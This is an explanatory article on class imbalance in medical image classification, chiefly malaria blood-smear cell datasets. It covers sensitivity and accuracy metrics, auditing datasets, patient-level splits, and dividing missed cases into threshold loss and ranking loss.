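# Class imbalance in medical image classifiers: why rare cases are missed, and how to detect and correct it

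## What class imbalance is and how missed cases are counted

Class imbalance is a large difference in the number of examples per class in a dataset. It is common in medical image collections because most cells, most tissue and most people screened are healthy. Diseased images are then the minority class, the one with few examples, and healthy images are the majority class. A classifier trained on such a collection to tell diseased images from healthy ones can be right about nearly every image and still miss much of the disease.

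The scarcity has several causes. Some conditions are uncommon. *DAL* (2026), a paper on training with imbalanced medical images, gives the example of melanomas, which are much rarer than benign skin lesions. For rheumatoid arthritis, *Image-based Joint-level Detection for Inflammation in Rheumatoid Arthritis* (2026) attributes the shortage of positive images to how few people recognize their symptoms early and seek care. Imbalance also occurs within the disease class. *C-Norm* (2026) points out that low-grade lesions substantially outnumber high-grade ones among abnormal cells.

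In malaria diagnosis, class imbalance occurs even within a single blood sample. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that malaria caused 287 million cases and 634,000 deaths in 2025, according to a release carried by allAfrica (2026). One standard way to diagnose it is to spread blood on a glass slide and look through a microscope for parasites inside the red cells. Even in a very sick patient, most red cells contain no parasites.

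In an invented dataset of 10,000 images, each of one red blood cell, 200 show a parasite and 9,800 do not. The prevalence, or share of positive cases, is 2%. The imbalance ratio, majority examples divided by minority examples, is 49 to 1, which the review *Strategies for Class-Imbalanced Learning in Multi-Sensor Medical Imaging* classes as severe (10 to 1 up to 100 to 1). Real datasets can be similarly imbalanced. Lebel, Dial and colleagues (2021), in *Label-free imaging and classification of live P. falciparum*, built a classifier for the deadliest malaria parasite from 12,938 healthy cells and 1,281 infected ones, about 10 to 1. Only 188 of the infected cells were schizonts, the last stage of the parasite's growth in the cell, so the ratio of healthy cells to schizonts was 69 to 1.

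### From an image to a positive call

A computer represents an image as a grid of numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes a common format in which each point of a gray image has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and each point of a color image has three such values. A classifier is a function that takes this grid and outputs a score. For medical images, it is most often a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters over the image and combines their responses through many layers. The filters and layers contain adjustable numbers called weights, and training means finding good values for them.

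The score is the logit, written z here. It equals the logarithm of the odds that the classifier assigns to the positive class, and the logistic function turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2 gives 0.88. A logit of −3.89 gives 0.02, or odds of 1 to 49, which are the same as the odds of picking an infected cell at random from the example.

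A probability is not yet an answer. For that someone has to fix a decision threshold, the probability above which a case counts as positive. The default is 0.5, a convention with nothing medical in it. A cell with a probability of 0.3 falls below that line and counts as uninfected, although 0.3 is fifteen times the share of infected cells in the set. (Whether 0.3 really means three in ten is a matter of calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.)

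Training needs images with known labels: y = 1 for an infected cell, y = 0 for an uninfected one. For each image the program computes a loss, a number that is small when the probability fits the label and large when it does not. The usual choice for two classes is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms contributes to the loss for each cell, depending on whether the cell is infected. An infected cell has a loss of 0.11 if p = 0.9 and 3.91 if p = 0.02. An uninfected cell with p = 0.02 has a loss of 0.02, because p is close to the correct value of 0.

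The program then averages the loss over the images and changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average fastest. A number called the learning rate sets the size of this change, called a gradient step, and training repeats the step many thousands of times. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the step for the simplest classifier of this kind, logistic regression, where each example contributes the difference between prediction and label, p − y, multiplied by its input values. In a neural network, the same difference acts on the logit. At p = 0.5, an infected cell pushes its logit up and an uninfected cell pushes its logit down with the same strength, 0.5.

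Class imbalance affects training because each image has the same weight in the average loss. A program that ignores the image and assigns every cell the same probability of infection, p, has an average loss of 0.69 at p = 0.5. If gradient steps lower p to 0.02, the average loss drops to 0.098. The loss stops falling there because the upward push on p from the infected cells (200 × 0.98 = 196) cancels the downward push from the uninfected ones (9,800 × 0.02 = 196). The loss has fallen by six sevenths, but the program has learned only the prevalence, and with a threshold of 0.5 it detects no infected cells.

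Real classifiers do learn from the images, but class imbalance still pushes them toward the common class. In work by Lebel and colleagues, the excess of healthy cells biased the cross-entropy loss and obscured the rarer classes' contribution to it, so they changed the class weights in the loss.

### The confusion matrix

Suppose a trained classifier, A, labels a new set of 10,000 cells with the same make-up as the training set. Each cell falls into one of four groups, depending on its true class and the class A assigned. The table of the four counts is called the confusion matrix.

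| | Called infected | Called uninfected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 150 (true positives) | 50 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Uninfected | 98 (false positives) | 9,702 (true negatives) | 9,800 |
| Total | 248 | 9,752 | 10,000 |

The false negatives are the missed cases and the false positives are the false alarms. Four ratios come out of the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier calls positive: 150 / 200 = 75%.
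- Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it calls negative: 9,702 / 9,800 = 99%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of positive calls that are correct: 150 / 248 = 60%.
- Accuracy is the share of all calls that are correct: (150 + 9,702) / 10,000 = 98.5%.

Computer scientists usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". Having two names for the same measure causes mistakes. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* that the organizers of three of 138 biomedical image competitions had unknowingly ranked entrants on two versions of the same measure.

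Sensitivity is calculated only from the row of infected cells and specificity only from the row of uninfected ones, so neither changes merely because the proportion of the two classes does. Positive predictive value does change, because it is calculated from a column that mixes the classes. If half of the 10,000 cells were infected, the same 75% sensitivity and 99% specificity would give 3,750 true positives and 50 false positives, for a positive predictive value of almost 99% instead of 60%. A malaria classifier therefore needs an unusually high specificity, since even a 1% error rate on 9,800 healthy cells produces 98 false positives.

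All four ratios also depend on the threshold. (The AUROC, the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, does not.)

### Ninety-eight percent accurate and blind

A program that calls every cell uninfected labels 9,800 out of 10,000 cells correctly, so its accuracy is 98% and its specificity is 100%. Its sensitivity is zero because it misses all 200 infected cells, and its positive predictive value is undefined because it makes no positive calls.

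Classifier A, which finds 150 infected cells, is half a percentage point more accurate than this program. A classifier B that finds 190 of the 200 infected cells but raises 294 false alarms has an accuracy of 97.0%, one percentage point below the program, which does not use the images at all. When one class is rare, a useless classifier can have a higher accuracy than a useful one, which is known as the accuracy paradox.

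Accuracy was a misleading measure for rare events long before machine learning. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes an early example from tornado forecasting. In 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 experimental forecasts, 96.6% of which were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that predicting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley's forecasts were still useful, because he predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred, whereas 100 tornado warnings issued at random would have caught about two by Gilbert's formula. Gilbert traced the fallacy of judging the forecasts by accuracy to the assumption that a rare event and its absence are equally hard to predict.

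Medical imaging studies still report accuracy on imbalanced data. The review *On the usage of artificial intelligence in leprosy care* found 22 studies that reported accuracy, only one of which had balanced classes. Just 14 studies in the review reported sensitivity. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) suggests that accuracy is popular because it is easy to interpret, and recommends reporting it alongside the score of a program that guesses at random in proportion to the prevalence. In the running example, such a program would call a random 2% of cells infected and be 96.1% accurate.

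A baseline makes a published accuracy easier to interpret. Lebel and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.9% for telling infected from healthy cells. Their validation set held 6,467 healthy images and 642 infected ones, so a program that always answered "healthy" would have scored 91%, which is the baseline. The eight-point gap reflects real skill, as the sensitivity of 94.7% confirms. In the running example, the same 98.9% would be less than one point above the baseline.

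### What each kind of error costs

Accuracy also gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight, which would be a fault even if the classes were equal in size. In malaria, a miss is usually more dangerous. According to WHO's *Malaria* (2025), infection with *Plasmodium falciparum* can progress to severe illness and death if treatment does not begin within 24 hours. After a false alarm, the patient takes a drug for a disease they do not have, while the real cause of the fever may go untreated. Unnecessary treatment also harms the public. WHO recommends treatment only after a positive test, to keep the artemisinin drugs effective, because no replacement is likely for several years.

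One way to bring this into the count is to give each error a price. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for testing image analysis, uses the example of a miss that costs five times as much as a false alarm. That ratio is an illustration and nobody measured it for malaria, but it changes the picture:

| Program | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Cost at 5 to 1 |
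|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always negative | 200 | 0 | 98.0% | 0% | none | 1,000 |
| Classifier A | 50 | 98 | 98.5% | 75% | 60% | 348 |
| Classifier B | 10 | 294 | 97.0% | 95% | 39% | 344 |

The always-negative program drops from second place to last, far behind the others. A and B are almost level. A does better when the weighting ratio is below 4.9 to 1, and B does better when it is above that.

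Sensitivity should be read alongside other measures, because a program that calls every cell infected has a sensitivity of 100% but a positive predictive value of 2%. Both that program and the always-negative one score only 50% on balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. But Reinke and colleagues caution that under strong imbalance, balanced accuracy can also stay high despite many false positives. Classifier B, for example, has a balanced accuracy of 96% although three in five of its positive calls are wrong. The safest practice is to report the four counts themselves.

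A classifier can miss many infected cells and still detect the infected patient. If 2% of a patient's red cells contain parasites, a sample of 10,000 cells includes about 200 infected ones, and a classifier that misses 50 of them still flags 150. But at a specificity of 99%, it also flags about 100 of every 10,000 cells from an uninfected person, so a patient with very few parasites is hard to distinguish from someone with none.

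### Where the sensitivity goes

A confusion matrix shows that classifier A missed 50 cells, but not why. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-running disagreement among researchers about the cause of such misses. A classifier can lose sensitivity because it scores infected cells higher than most uninfected ones but still below the decision threshold of 0.5. The majority class may also dominate the early gradient steps, and training may end before the classifier has caught up on the minority class. Or the classifier may have too few examples to learn from, so that it memorizes the 200 infected cells in its training set and fails to recognize new ones.

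## Counting the rare cases and setting the sensitivity required

A developer can find much of what will limit a malaria classifier before training it by counting the infected cells in the dataset and the patients they came from, and by checking which forms of the parasite are scarce. These numbers also limit what a later test can prove, so this is the time to write down the sensitivity the classifier must reach.

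### Patients, images and cells

The size of a blood-smear dataset can be counted in images, photographs or patients. *Deep learning-based malaria parasite detection* describes a dataset of 190,399 small labeled images, taken from 5,941 microscope photographs of blood from 350 patients. Cells from one patient tend to look alike because they share a slide, a stain and an infection, so the hundredth infected cell from one patient adds less information than the first from a new patient.

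Survey statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose each patient contributes m cells, and ρ is the correlation between cells from the same patient (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are interchangeable). For estimating an average such as sensitivity, n cells are then worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 5,000 infected cells from 20 patients, or 250 cells each. If ρ is 0.1, a modest value chosen for illustration, they are worth 193 independent cells. If ρ is 1, they are worth 20. The audit should therefore record infected patients, images with at least one infected cell, and infected cells, along with how the cells are spread over the patients, since one very sick person can supply half of them.

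The imbalance ratio and the absolute number of minority examples need separate entries. A set with 20 infected cells in 1,000 has the same 49-to-1 ratio as a set with 20,000 in a million, but only the larger set shows much of the variety among parasites. The ratio affects the decision threshold and early training, while the absolute number affects whether the classifier can learn the rare class at all. In the running example, discarding 9,600 of the 9,800 uninfected cells would bring the ratio to 1 to 1 but leave the number of infected cells at 200.

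Altered copies of an image don't add to the number of rare cases. In *Image-Based Detection and Classification of Malaria Parasites and Leukocytes*, Sora-Cardenas, Fong-Amaris and colleagues (2025) rotated and flipped images of 4,364 training parasites to make 26,184 images. An audit should record 4,364 parasites.

### Keeping each patient in one split

Developers usually split a dataset into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final evaluation. If cells from the same patient are in both the training and test sets, the classifier can score well on the test partly because it was trained on that patient's stain.

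In *Pre-trained convolutional neural networks as feature extractors toward improved malaria parasite detection*, Rajaraman, Antani and colleagues (2018) compared two ways of splitting a widely used set of 27,558 cell images from the US National Library of Medicine. They used five-fold cross-validation, cutting the data into five parts and testing on each in turn after training on the other four. When they assigned cells to the parts without regard to patient, their best network had a sensitivity of 98.1% and a specificity of 99.2%. When they kept all of each patient's cells in one part, sensitivity fell to 94.7% and specificity to 97.2%. The share of infected cells they missed nearly tripled, from 1.9% to 5.3%, and they attributed the drop in performance to differences in staining between patients. Splitting by patient still left the infected cells evenly spread, with between 2,657 and 2,832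 in each part.

Some researchers still split this set by image. Pongpanitanont, Suttidate and colleagues (2026) did so in *Automated Malaria Ring Form Classification in Blood Smear Images*, saying that the dataset had no patient identifiers, and reported 97% accuracy on the held-out tenth. They had taken the images from Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets. But the National Library of Medicine encodes the patient in each file name and publishes lists that match cells to patients. The 97% figure probably overestimates accuracy on new patients, and the researchers themselves note that splitting by patient usually gives more conservative results.

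The list for infected cells has 151 entries for 150 patients, because one patient's slide was photographed with two microscopes. The list for uninfected cells has 201 entries, since many of these cells came from the slides of infected patients. A developer should merge the two lists before splitting the data, so that a patient's infected and uninfected cells stay together, and should make any rotated copies only after the split.

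### What two public malaria sets contain

The NLM set was built with equal numbers of infected and uninfected cells, 13,779 of each. The infected cells came from 150 patients with *P. falciparum* at one hospital in Bangladesh, and another 50 people in the set had no malaria.

The other well-known set is the Broad Institute's *P. vivax (malaria) infected human blood smears*, usually called BBBC041 after its catalog number. It has whole microscope images with a labeled box around each cell, and over 95% of the cells are uninfected red cells. Its labels also distinguish four forms of the parasite. Rings grow into trophozoites and then schizonts, while gametocytes are the sexual form.

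*MalariAI* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for the published training and test splits. Dataset Ninja's statistics page, *P. Vivax (Malaria) Infected Human Blood Smears Dataset*, adds the number of images containing each type.

| Cell type in BBBC041 | Training | Test | Total | Images containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninfected red cells | 77,420 | 5,614 | 83,034 | 1,328 |
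| Trophozoites | 1,473 | 111 | 1,584 | 655 |
| Rings | 353 | 169 | 522 | 301 |
| Schizonts | 179 | 11 | 190 | 166 |
| Gametocytes | 144 | 12 | 156 | 147 |

The training split has 2,149 infected cells and 36 times as many uninfected ones. The test split has 303 infected cells and about 19 times as many uninfected ones. In the training split, uninfected cells outnumber gametocytes 537 to 1. Rings make up 16% of the infected cells in training but 56% in the test split, so a single sensitivity figure for all stages mostly measures performance on a stage that was scarce in training.

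Published totals for BBBC041 disagree, so it is worth counting the boxes in the label files directly. Hung, Lopes and colleagues (2018), who assembled the data, reported around 100,000 cells in *Applying Faster R-CNN for Object Detection on Malaria Images*. The Broad Institute gives about 80,000, and Dataset Ninja counts 86,035 boxes. Apurba and colleagues add that the annotators boxed only some of the healthy cells. If so, the true ratio is higher than the one in the table.

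### From the datasets to real smears

Neither set has the proportions of an ordinary smear. Parasitemia is the share of a patient's red blood cells that carry parasites. The 50% in the NLM set doesn't measure it, because the curators chose that proportion. In BBBC041, sample preparation distorted the proportion. Hung and colleagues report that the laboratory in Manaus, Brazil, concentrated the parasites before making the smears, and that the samples from Thailand were cultured until the parasites became schizonts. For comparison, a sample report in *Fully-automated patient-level malaria assessment on field-prepared thin blood film microscopy images* (2019) estimates 11,900 parasites per 4,772,800 red cells, which is a parasitemia of about 0.25%, or about 400 uninfected cells for each infected one.

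Training and testing a classifier on the NLM set can show how well it separates cropped images of infected and uninfected cells, for one parasite species and one hospital's slides, but not what share of its positive calls would be correct on a smear. With the sensitivity and specificity from the patient-level results of Rajaraman and colleagues, this share, the positive predictive value, is 97% on the balanced set, 41% when 2% of cells are infected, and 8% when 0.25% are.

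Rajaraman and colleagues also calculated that their model must examine 11 red cells to return 10 positive results. This figure cannot apply to a patient's smear, because at a parasitemia of 2%, 11 cells contain on average only 0.2 infected ones.

BBBC041 is better suited to testing whether a program can find parasites among crowded healthy cells, and it allows sensitivity to be measured separately for each parasite stage. But all the samples came from patients infected with *P. vivax*, so it can't show how often a program would raise an alarm about a healthy person. The Broad Institute's description also mentions no patient identifiers. Without them, developers making new splits can at best keep all the cells from each image in the same split.

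Preparing such a set can remove even its realistic features. In *Multi-stage malaria parasite recognition by deep learning*, Li, Du and colleagues (2021) cropped the cells out of BBBC041, kept about 5,000 of the uninfected red cells and drew 100 test images at random from each of six classes. Four of the classes were parasite stages, so two thirds of the test cells were infected. This gives each stage enough test images for a meaningful comparison, but it uses many of the rare cells and leaves only 44 of the 144 gametocytes for training.

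### Rare forms inside the infected class

A high sensitivity for "infected" can hide a form of the parasite that the classifier never finds. The Colombian thick-smear dataset of Sora-Cardenas and colleagues has 6,188 parasites from 100 slides, of which 5,927 are trophozoites, 147 are gametocytes and 114 are schizonts. A program that found every trophozoite but no gametocytes or schizonts would have a sensitivity of 95.8% across all parasites.

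Species counts can be just as uneven. The training and validation images in *Automatic patient-level recognition of four Plasmodium species on thin blood smear* include 43,545 red cells infected with *P. falciparum* but only 2,732 infected with *P. malariae*.

Some of these gaps are biological, so collecting more slides of the same kind may not fill them. According to *Rotating-crystal Malaria Diagnosis* (2013), schizonts of *P. falciparum* are not normally found in circulating blood because they lodge in small vessels, whereas those of *P. vivax* do circulate. A classifier for *P. falciparum* may therefore hardly need to recognize schizonts in ordinary smears. The NLM cell images are labeled only "parasitized" or "uninfected", so anyone who wants counts by stage has to relabel them.

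Even careful experts can disagree about rare stages. Hung and colleagues asked two experts from different laboratories to annotate the same test images. One found 28 schizonts and 75 gametocytes, and the other found 98 and 242. Their totals for all four stages were much closer, at 752 and 817, so they disagreed mainly about which stage a parasite had reached. Each also set aside some cells as too difficult to classify (218 and 119). The audit should count these cells too, because excluding them makes the test easier and can raise the measured sensitivity.

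### Rare findings in chest X-rays

Chest X-rays have the same problem with many more classes. CXR-LT is a series of competitions for programs that classify X-rays when some findings are much rarer than others. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, which had 142,928 training images, 1,400 test images and 30 findings. The organizers grouped the findings by frequency, from common (over 10%) to very rare (under 0.1%).

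In the training set, 0.1% is 143 images, almost exactly the number of gametocytes in the BBBC041 training split, although the ratio is about 1,000 to 1 instead of 537 to 1. In a test set with the same proportions, 0.1% is one or two images. Dong and colleagues scored each finding by average precision, which summarizes positive predictive value over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. The scores were erratic, as one would expect with so few images. The runner-up's score fell from 0.74 on common findings to 0.33 on very rare ones, while the winner's fell from 0.73 on common findings to 0.47 on rare ones, then rose to 0.83 on very rare ones. On hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung), the winner scored 1 and the runner-up 0.013. If a couple of images decide the score, neither number is good evidence of how the programs would do on the next hundred patients.

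*CXR-LT 2024* reports that the organizers of the previous edition added 19 findings after checking that the dataset had enough cases for reliable evaluation.

Label errors also do more harm to a rare class. The 2026 training labels came from software that extracted findings from radiologists' reports. If such software wrongly assigned a finding to one image per thousand, it would add about 143 false cases, as many as the real cases of a finding with 0.1% prevalence. For the rarest classes, somebody should check the labels against the images.

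### Writing down the requirement

*Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis* (2022) argues that neglecting clinical needs has seriously hampered past work on malaria. It recommends judging algorithms patient by patient, with attention to false positive rates, variation between patients and the limit of detection (the lowest parasitemia at which the test still works).

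A developer can turn this advice into a short written requirement before training starts. The example below is for a program that marks suspicious cells for a microscopist. Its figures are invented, and real ones would have to come from the clinicians who will use the program.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended population | Patients of any age with fever at rural clinics, with or without malaria; stained thin smears, photographed by phone |
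| Unit of decision | One red cell, which a microscopist then checks |
| Minimum sensitivity | 95% of infected cells overall and 90% of each stage, in patients absent from the training set |
| Tolerable false alarms | At most one for each infected cell found, at a parasitemia of 0.25% |

The last line sets a minimum positive predictive value of 50%, from which the required specificity follows. If π is the share of infected cells and PPV is the positive predictive value, the highest tolerable false alarm rate is

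1 − specificity = sensitivity × π / (1 − π) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

With a sensitivity of 95% and π = 0.0025, the allowable false-positive rate is 0.24%, so the program needs a specificity of 99.76%. At a parasitemia of 2%, a specificity of 98.1% would be enough. The patient-level specificity of 97.2% that Rajaraman and colleagues achieved is too low in both cases. A tolerance for false alarms therefore means little unless the requirement also specifies the population.

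Which count in the audit matters most depends on what the program classifies, such as a cell or a patient. If it combines the results for many cells to decide whether a patient has malaria, the number of uninfected patients limits how well a test can measure false alarms. The NLM cell set has 50 uninfected patients, so one false alarm would change the specificity by two percentage points. The test set in *Automatic patient-level recognition of four Plasmodium species on thin blood smear* has 170 patients from several French hospitals, of whom 54 are uninfected.

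Sometimes the audit shows that the data include too few rare cases to test the requirement. The BBBC041 test split has only 11 schizonts. A program that finds ten of them passes the 90% minimum and a program that finds nine fails with 82%, but a difference of one schizont could easily be chance. The developer then has to find more schizonts for the test or exclude that stage from the program's stated use.

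## Measuring how much sensitivity is lost at the decision threshold

The audit shows how rare the infected cells are. Once a classifier has learned from them, the sensitivity it loses at the decision threshold is the easiest to measure and recover. A classifier can give every cell the correct probability of infection and still miss most of the infected cells at a threshold of 0.5. Bayes' rule explains why and leads to a simple test on validation data.

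### The prior odds inside the logit

A program that gives every cell the same probability has the lowest loss when that probability equals the prevalence. The same holds within any group of cells that look alike, so a flexible classifier trained long enough on enough images gives each cell a probability p equal to the share of infected cells among cells that look like it. *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (Buda, Maki and Mazurowski, 2018) relies on the same property, which is that a neural network's outputs estimate the probability of each class given the image.

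Bayes' rule splits this probability into a part that depends on the image and a part that does not. Let π be the share of infected cells in the training set, and let f₁(x) and f₀(x) be the frequencies of an image x among infected and uninfected cells. Then

p = π f₁(x) / [π f₁(x) + (1 − π) f₀(x)]

The logit, the logarithm of the odds p / (1 − p), is then

z = ln[f₁(x) / f₀(x)] + ln[π / (1 − π)]

The first term is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the image is among infected cells than among uninfected ones. The second is the log prior odds, a constant that is the same for every image. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021) uses this decomposition and notes that changing the threshold can offset this constant.

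The constant is 0 when the classes are equal in size. With 49 uninfected cells for each infected one, it is ln(1/49) = −3.89, which lowers every logit by 3.89. A probability above 0.5 means a logit above 0, so with this imbalance a cell is classified as infected only if its image is more than 49 times as common among infected cells as among uninfected ones.

A threshold of 0.5 minimizes the expected number of errors. If a cell has probability p of being infected, calling it infected is wrong with probability 1 − p, and calling it uninfected is wrong with probability p, so calling it infected is less likely to be wrong only when p is above 0.5. But when one class is rare, minimizing errors means missing most of that class.

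### A worked example with two bell curves

Suppose the classifier reduces each image to a single score s. Among uninfected cells s follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and among infected cells it follows N(2,1). The two curves overlap, because some healthy cells have specks of stain that look like parasites and some parasites are faint. For these curves the log-likelihood ratio works out to 2s − 2, so

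z = 2s − 2 + ln[π / (1 − π)]

When the two classes are equally common, the logit crosses 0 at s = 1, halfway between the two means. The classifier then correctly labels 84% of infected cells and 84% of uninfected ones.

At a prevalence of 2%, the crossing moves to s = 2.95, well above the value for the average infected cell, and sensitivity falls to 17%. The classifier finds 34 of the 200 infected cells in the running example and raises 16 false alarms among the 9,800 uninfected cells. Its accuracy is 98.2%, slightly better than the 98.0% of a program that labels every cell "uninfected".

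A typical infected cell has s = 2, which means its image is 7.4 times as common among infected cells as among uninfected ones. With equal classes, the probability that the cell is infected would be 0.88. At a prevalence of 2%, the probability is only 0.13, so the classifier labels the cell uninfected.

*Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) gives general formulas for two such curves with means a distance Δ apart, when the classifier demands a likelihood ratio of at least δ:

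sensitivity = Φ[(Δ²/2 − ln δ) / Δ]

specificity = Φ[(Δ²/2 + ln δ) / Δ]

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. Setting Δ = 2 and δ = 49 reproduces the figures above. At 10% prevalence (δ = 9), sensitivity would be 46%. At 0.25% prevalence, as in an ordinary smear (δ = 399), it would be 2%, so the classifier would find on average fewer than one of the 25 infected cells among 10,000.

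One remedy is to lower the threshold. *Dealing with Class Imbalance using Thresholding* (2016) shows that, for linear classifiers, a threshold equal to the minority class's share of the data offsets the imbalance. In the example, that threshold is 0.02, which moves the cutoff back to s = 1. The classifier then finds 168 infected cells but also raises about 1,555 false alarms. The table shows some thresholds in between.

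| Cut on s | Probability threshold | Infected cells found (of 200) | False alarms (of 9,800) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.02 | 168 | 1,555 | 10% |
| 2.07 | 0.15 | 95 | 190 | 33% |
| 2.50 | 0.29 | 62 | 61 | 50% |
| 2.95 | 0.50 | 34 | 16 | 68% |

None of these rows reflects a fault in training. The example classifier's probabilities are calculated from the exact curves, so they are correct, and 13% of the cells given a probability of 0.13 are infected. Further training would leave sensitivity at 17%, because the classifier already applies the threshold that minimizes errors, 0.5, to correct probabilities. To detect more infected cells, a developer has to change the threshold or find a score that better separates infected from uninfected cells.

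### The ROC curve and its area

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the classifier calls nothing infected. As the threshold drops past the cells one at a time, from the highest logit to the lowest, the curve moves to the top right, where the classifier calls everything infected. In the running example, each infected cell raises the curve by 1/200 and each uninfected cell moves it right by 1/9,800.

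The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the share of pairs of one infected and one uninfected cell in which the infected cell has the higher score. The running example has 1.96 million such pairs. In the two-curve model, the infected cell's score minus the uninfected cell's score has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92.

The area under the ROC curve is 0.92 at a prevalence of 50% and also at 2%. Subtracting 3.89 from every logit doesn't change the order of the cells, so the curve stays the same. Only the point for a threshold of 0.5 moves along it, from a false alarm rate of 16% to 0.16%. The ROC curve can therefore separate two kinds of loss. Threshold loss comes from operating at a bad point on the curve. Ranking loss occurs when too many uninfected cells score above infected ones, which lowers the curve itself.

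A developer cannot judge how large either loss is from the AUROC alone, since it averages over false alarm rates that nobody would accept. For a rare class, only the far left of the curve matters, where false alarm rates are low. *RadSight* (2026), which describes an AI model for X-rays and CT scans, gives an average AUROC of 0.81 over 82 abnormalities. The researchers set the threshold by Youden's index, which maximizes sensitivity plus specificity, and reached a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 72%. With the same rates on 10,000 blood cells, 200 of them infected, a malaria classifier would find 156 infected cells and raise about 2,700 false alarms.

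### Splitting the loss

The measurement needs a trained classifier, a validation set and the false alarm rate from the written requirement.

1. Run the classifier on validation images from patients who are absent from the training set, and save the logit of every cell.
2. Draw the ROC curve and mark the point that corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.
3. Find the highest tolerable false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and read off the sensitivity there.
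4. Subtract the sensitivity at 0.5 from this figure. The gap is the threshold loss. Whatever still separates the figure from the required sensitivity is ranking loss.

The example requirement from the audit asked for 95% sensitivity with at most one false alarm per infected cell found, which at a parasitemia of 2% allows a false alarm rate of 1.9%. The two-curve classifier has a sensitivity of 17% at a threshold of 0.5 and 47% at a false alarm rate of 1.9%. The threshold therefore accounts for 30 of the missing percentage points and the ranking for the other 48. (At that point the classifier still raises two false alarms per infected cell found, because the 1.9% assumes that it finds 95% of them. Holding it strictly to one would cut sensitivity to 31%.)

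A better classifier with the same fault might have means 3.71 apart instead of 2, which would give an AUROC of 0.996. Its sensitivity would be 79% at a threshold of 0.5 and 95% at a false alarm rate of 1.9%. All of the shortfall would then be threshold loss, so a new threshold would meet the requirement without retraining.

How much of the lost sensitivity is attributed to the threshold and how much to the ranking depends on the false-alarm rate the clinic can tolerate. The original classifier's threshold loss would be 67 points if the clinic could tolerate false alarms on 16% of uninfected cells, but zero if it could tolerate only 0.16%. Someone who picks the tolerance after seeing the curve can therefore attribute the loss to either the threshold or the ranking.

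The curve must come from images that the classifier has not trained on. Lin, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning-based electrical impedance spectroscopy analysis*, give an example from electrical measurements of mouth tissue. They had only 18 readings from high-risk patients and lowered the threshold until sensitivity on the training data was above 99.8%. At the same threshold, sensitivity on the test data was 78%. A developer who read the split from the training curve would have seen almost no ranking loss.

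The validation set also needs enough infected and uninfected cells to measure sensitivity precisely at the decision threshold. With 200 independent infected cells, a measured sensitivity of 47% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. With 20, the margin is about 22 points. For an ordinary smear, the requirement allowed a false alarm rate of 0.24%, and with 9,800 uninfected cells, just 23 false alarms determine that point on the curve.

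### Threshold and ranking losses in medical images

*Does deep learning model calibration improve performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification?* (Rajaraman, Ganesan and Antani, 2021) reports an experiment that shows both losses. The researchers trained networks on two sets of images, each with about five healthy images for every diseased one. One set had 1,000 photographs of healthy retinas and 200 of retinas damaged by diabetes, and the other had 226 normal chest X-rays and 45 that showed tuberculosis. The test sets had equal numbers of healthy and diseased images. The researchers compared a threshold of 0.5 with the threshold that gave the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. The counts below are derived from their published accuracies and F1 scores.

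| Test images | Threshold | Diseased images found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas (300 diseased, 300 healthy) | 0.50 | 148 | 3 |
| Retinas | 0.21 | 226 | 38 |
| Chest X-rays (100 diseased, 100 healthy) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.16 | 87 | 60 |

On the retinal images, the new threshold raised sensitivity from 49% to 75% and the false alarm rate from 1% to 13%. If a clinic could tolerate that false alarm rate, about half of the missed cases would be threshold loss. Both of the better thresholds are close to 0.17, the share of diseased images in training, which is roughly the threshold Bayes' rule gives for a balanced test set.

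On the chest X-rays the network found no tuberculosis at all at 0.5. The lower threshold seems to rescue it, with 87 of 100 cases found, but 60 of the 100 healthy patients also get a false alarm. A program that flagged 60% of X-rays at random would find 60 cases, so the ranking is only moderately better than chance. When Rajaraman and colleagues trained the same kind of network on 226 tuberculosis images instead of 45, it found 88 cases with 29 false alarms. Halving the false alarms at nearly the same sensitivity is an improvement in ranking, which no change of threshold could have achieved. (The experiment cannot show whether the extra images or the equal classes did it, because both changed together.)

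A classifier can still miss many cases even when its threshold is carefully chosen. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification* (2026), Chen, Su and colleagues trained a network on bone X-rays with five normal studies for each abnormal one and chose the threshold on validation data. The network still missed 36% of the abnormal studies at a false alarm rate of 7%. These misses are all ranking loss, because moving the threshold could not recover them without raising the false alarm rate.

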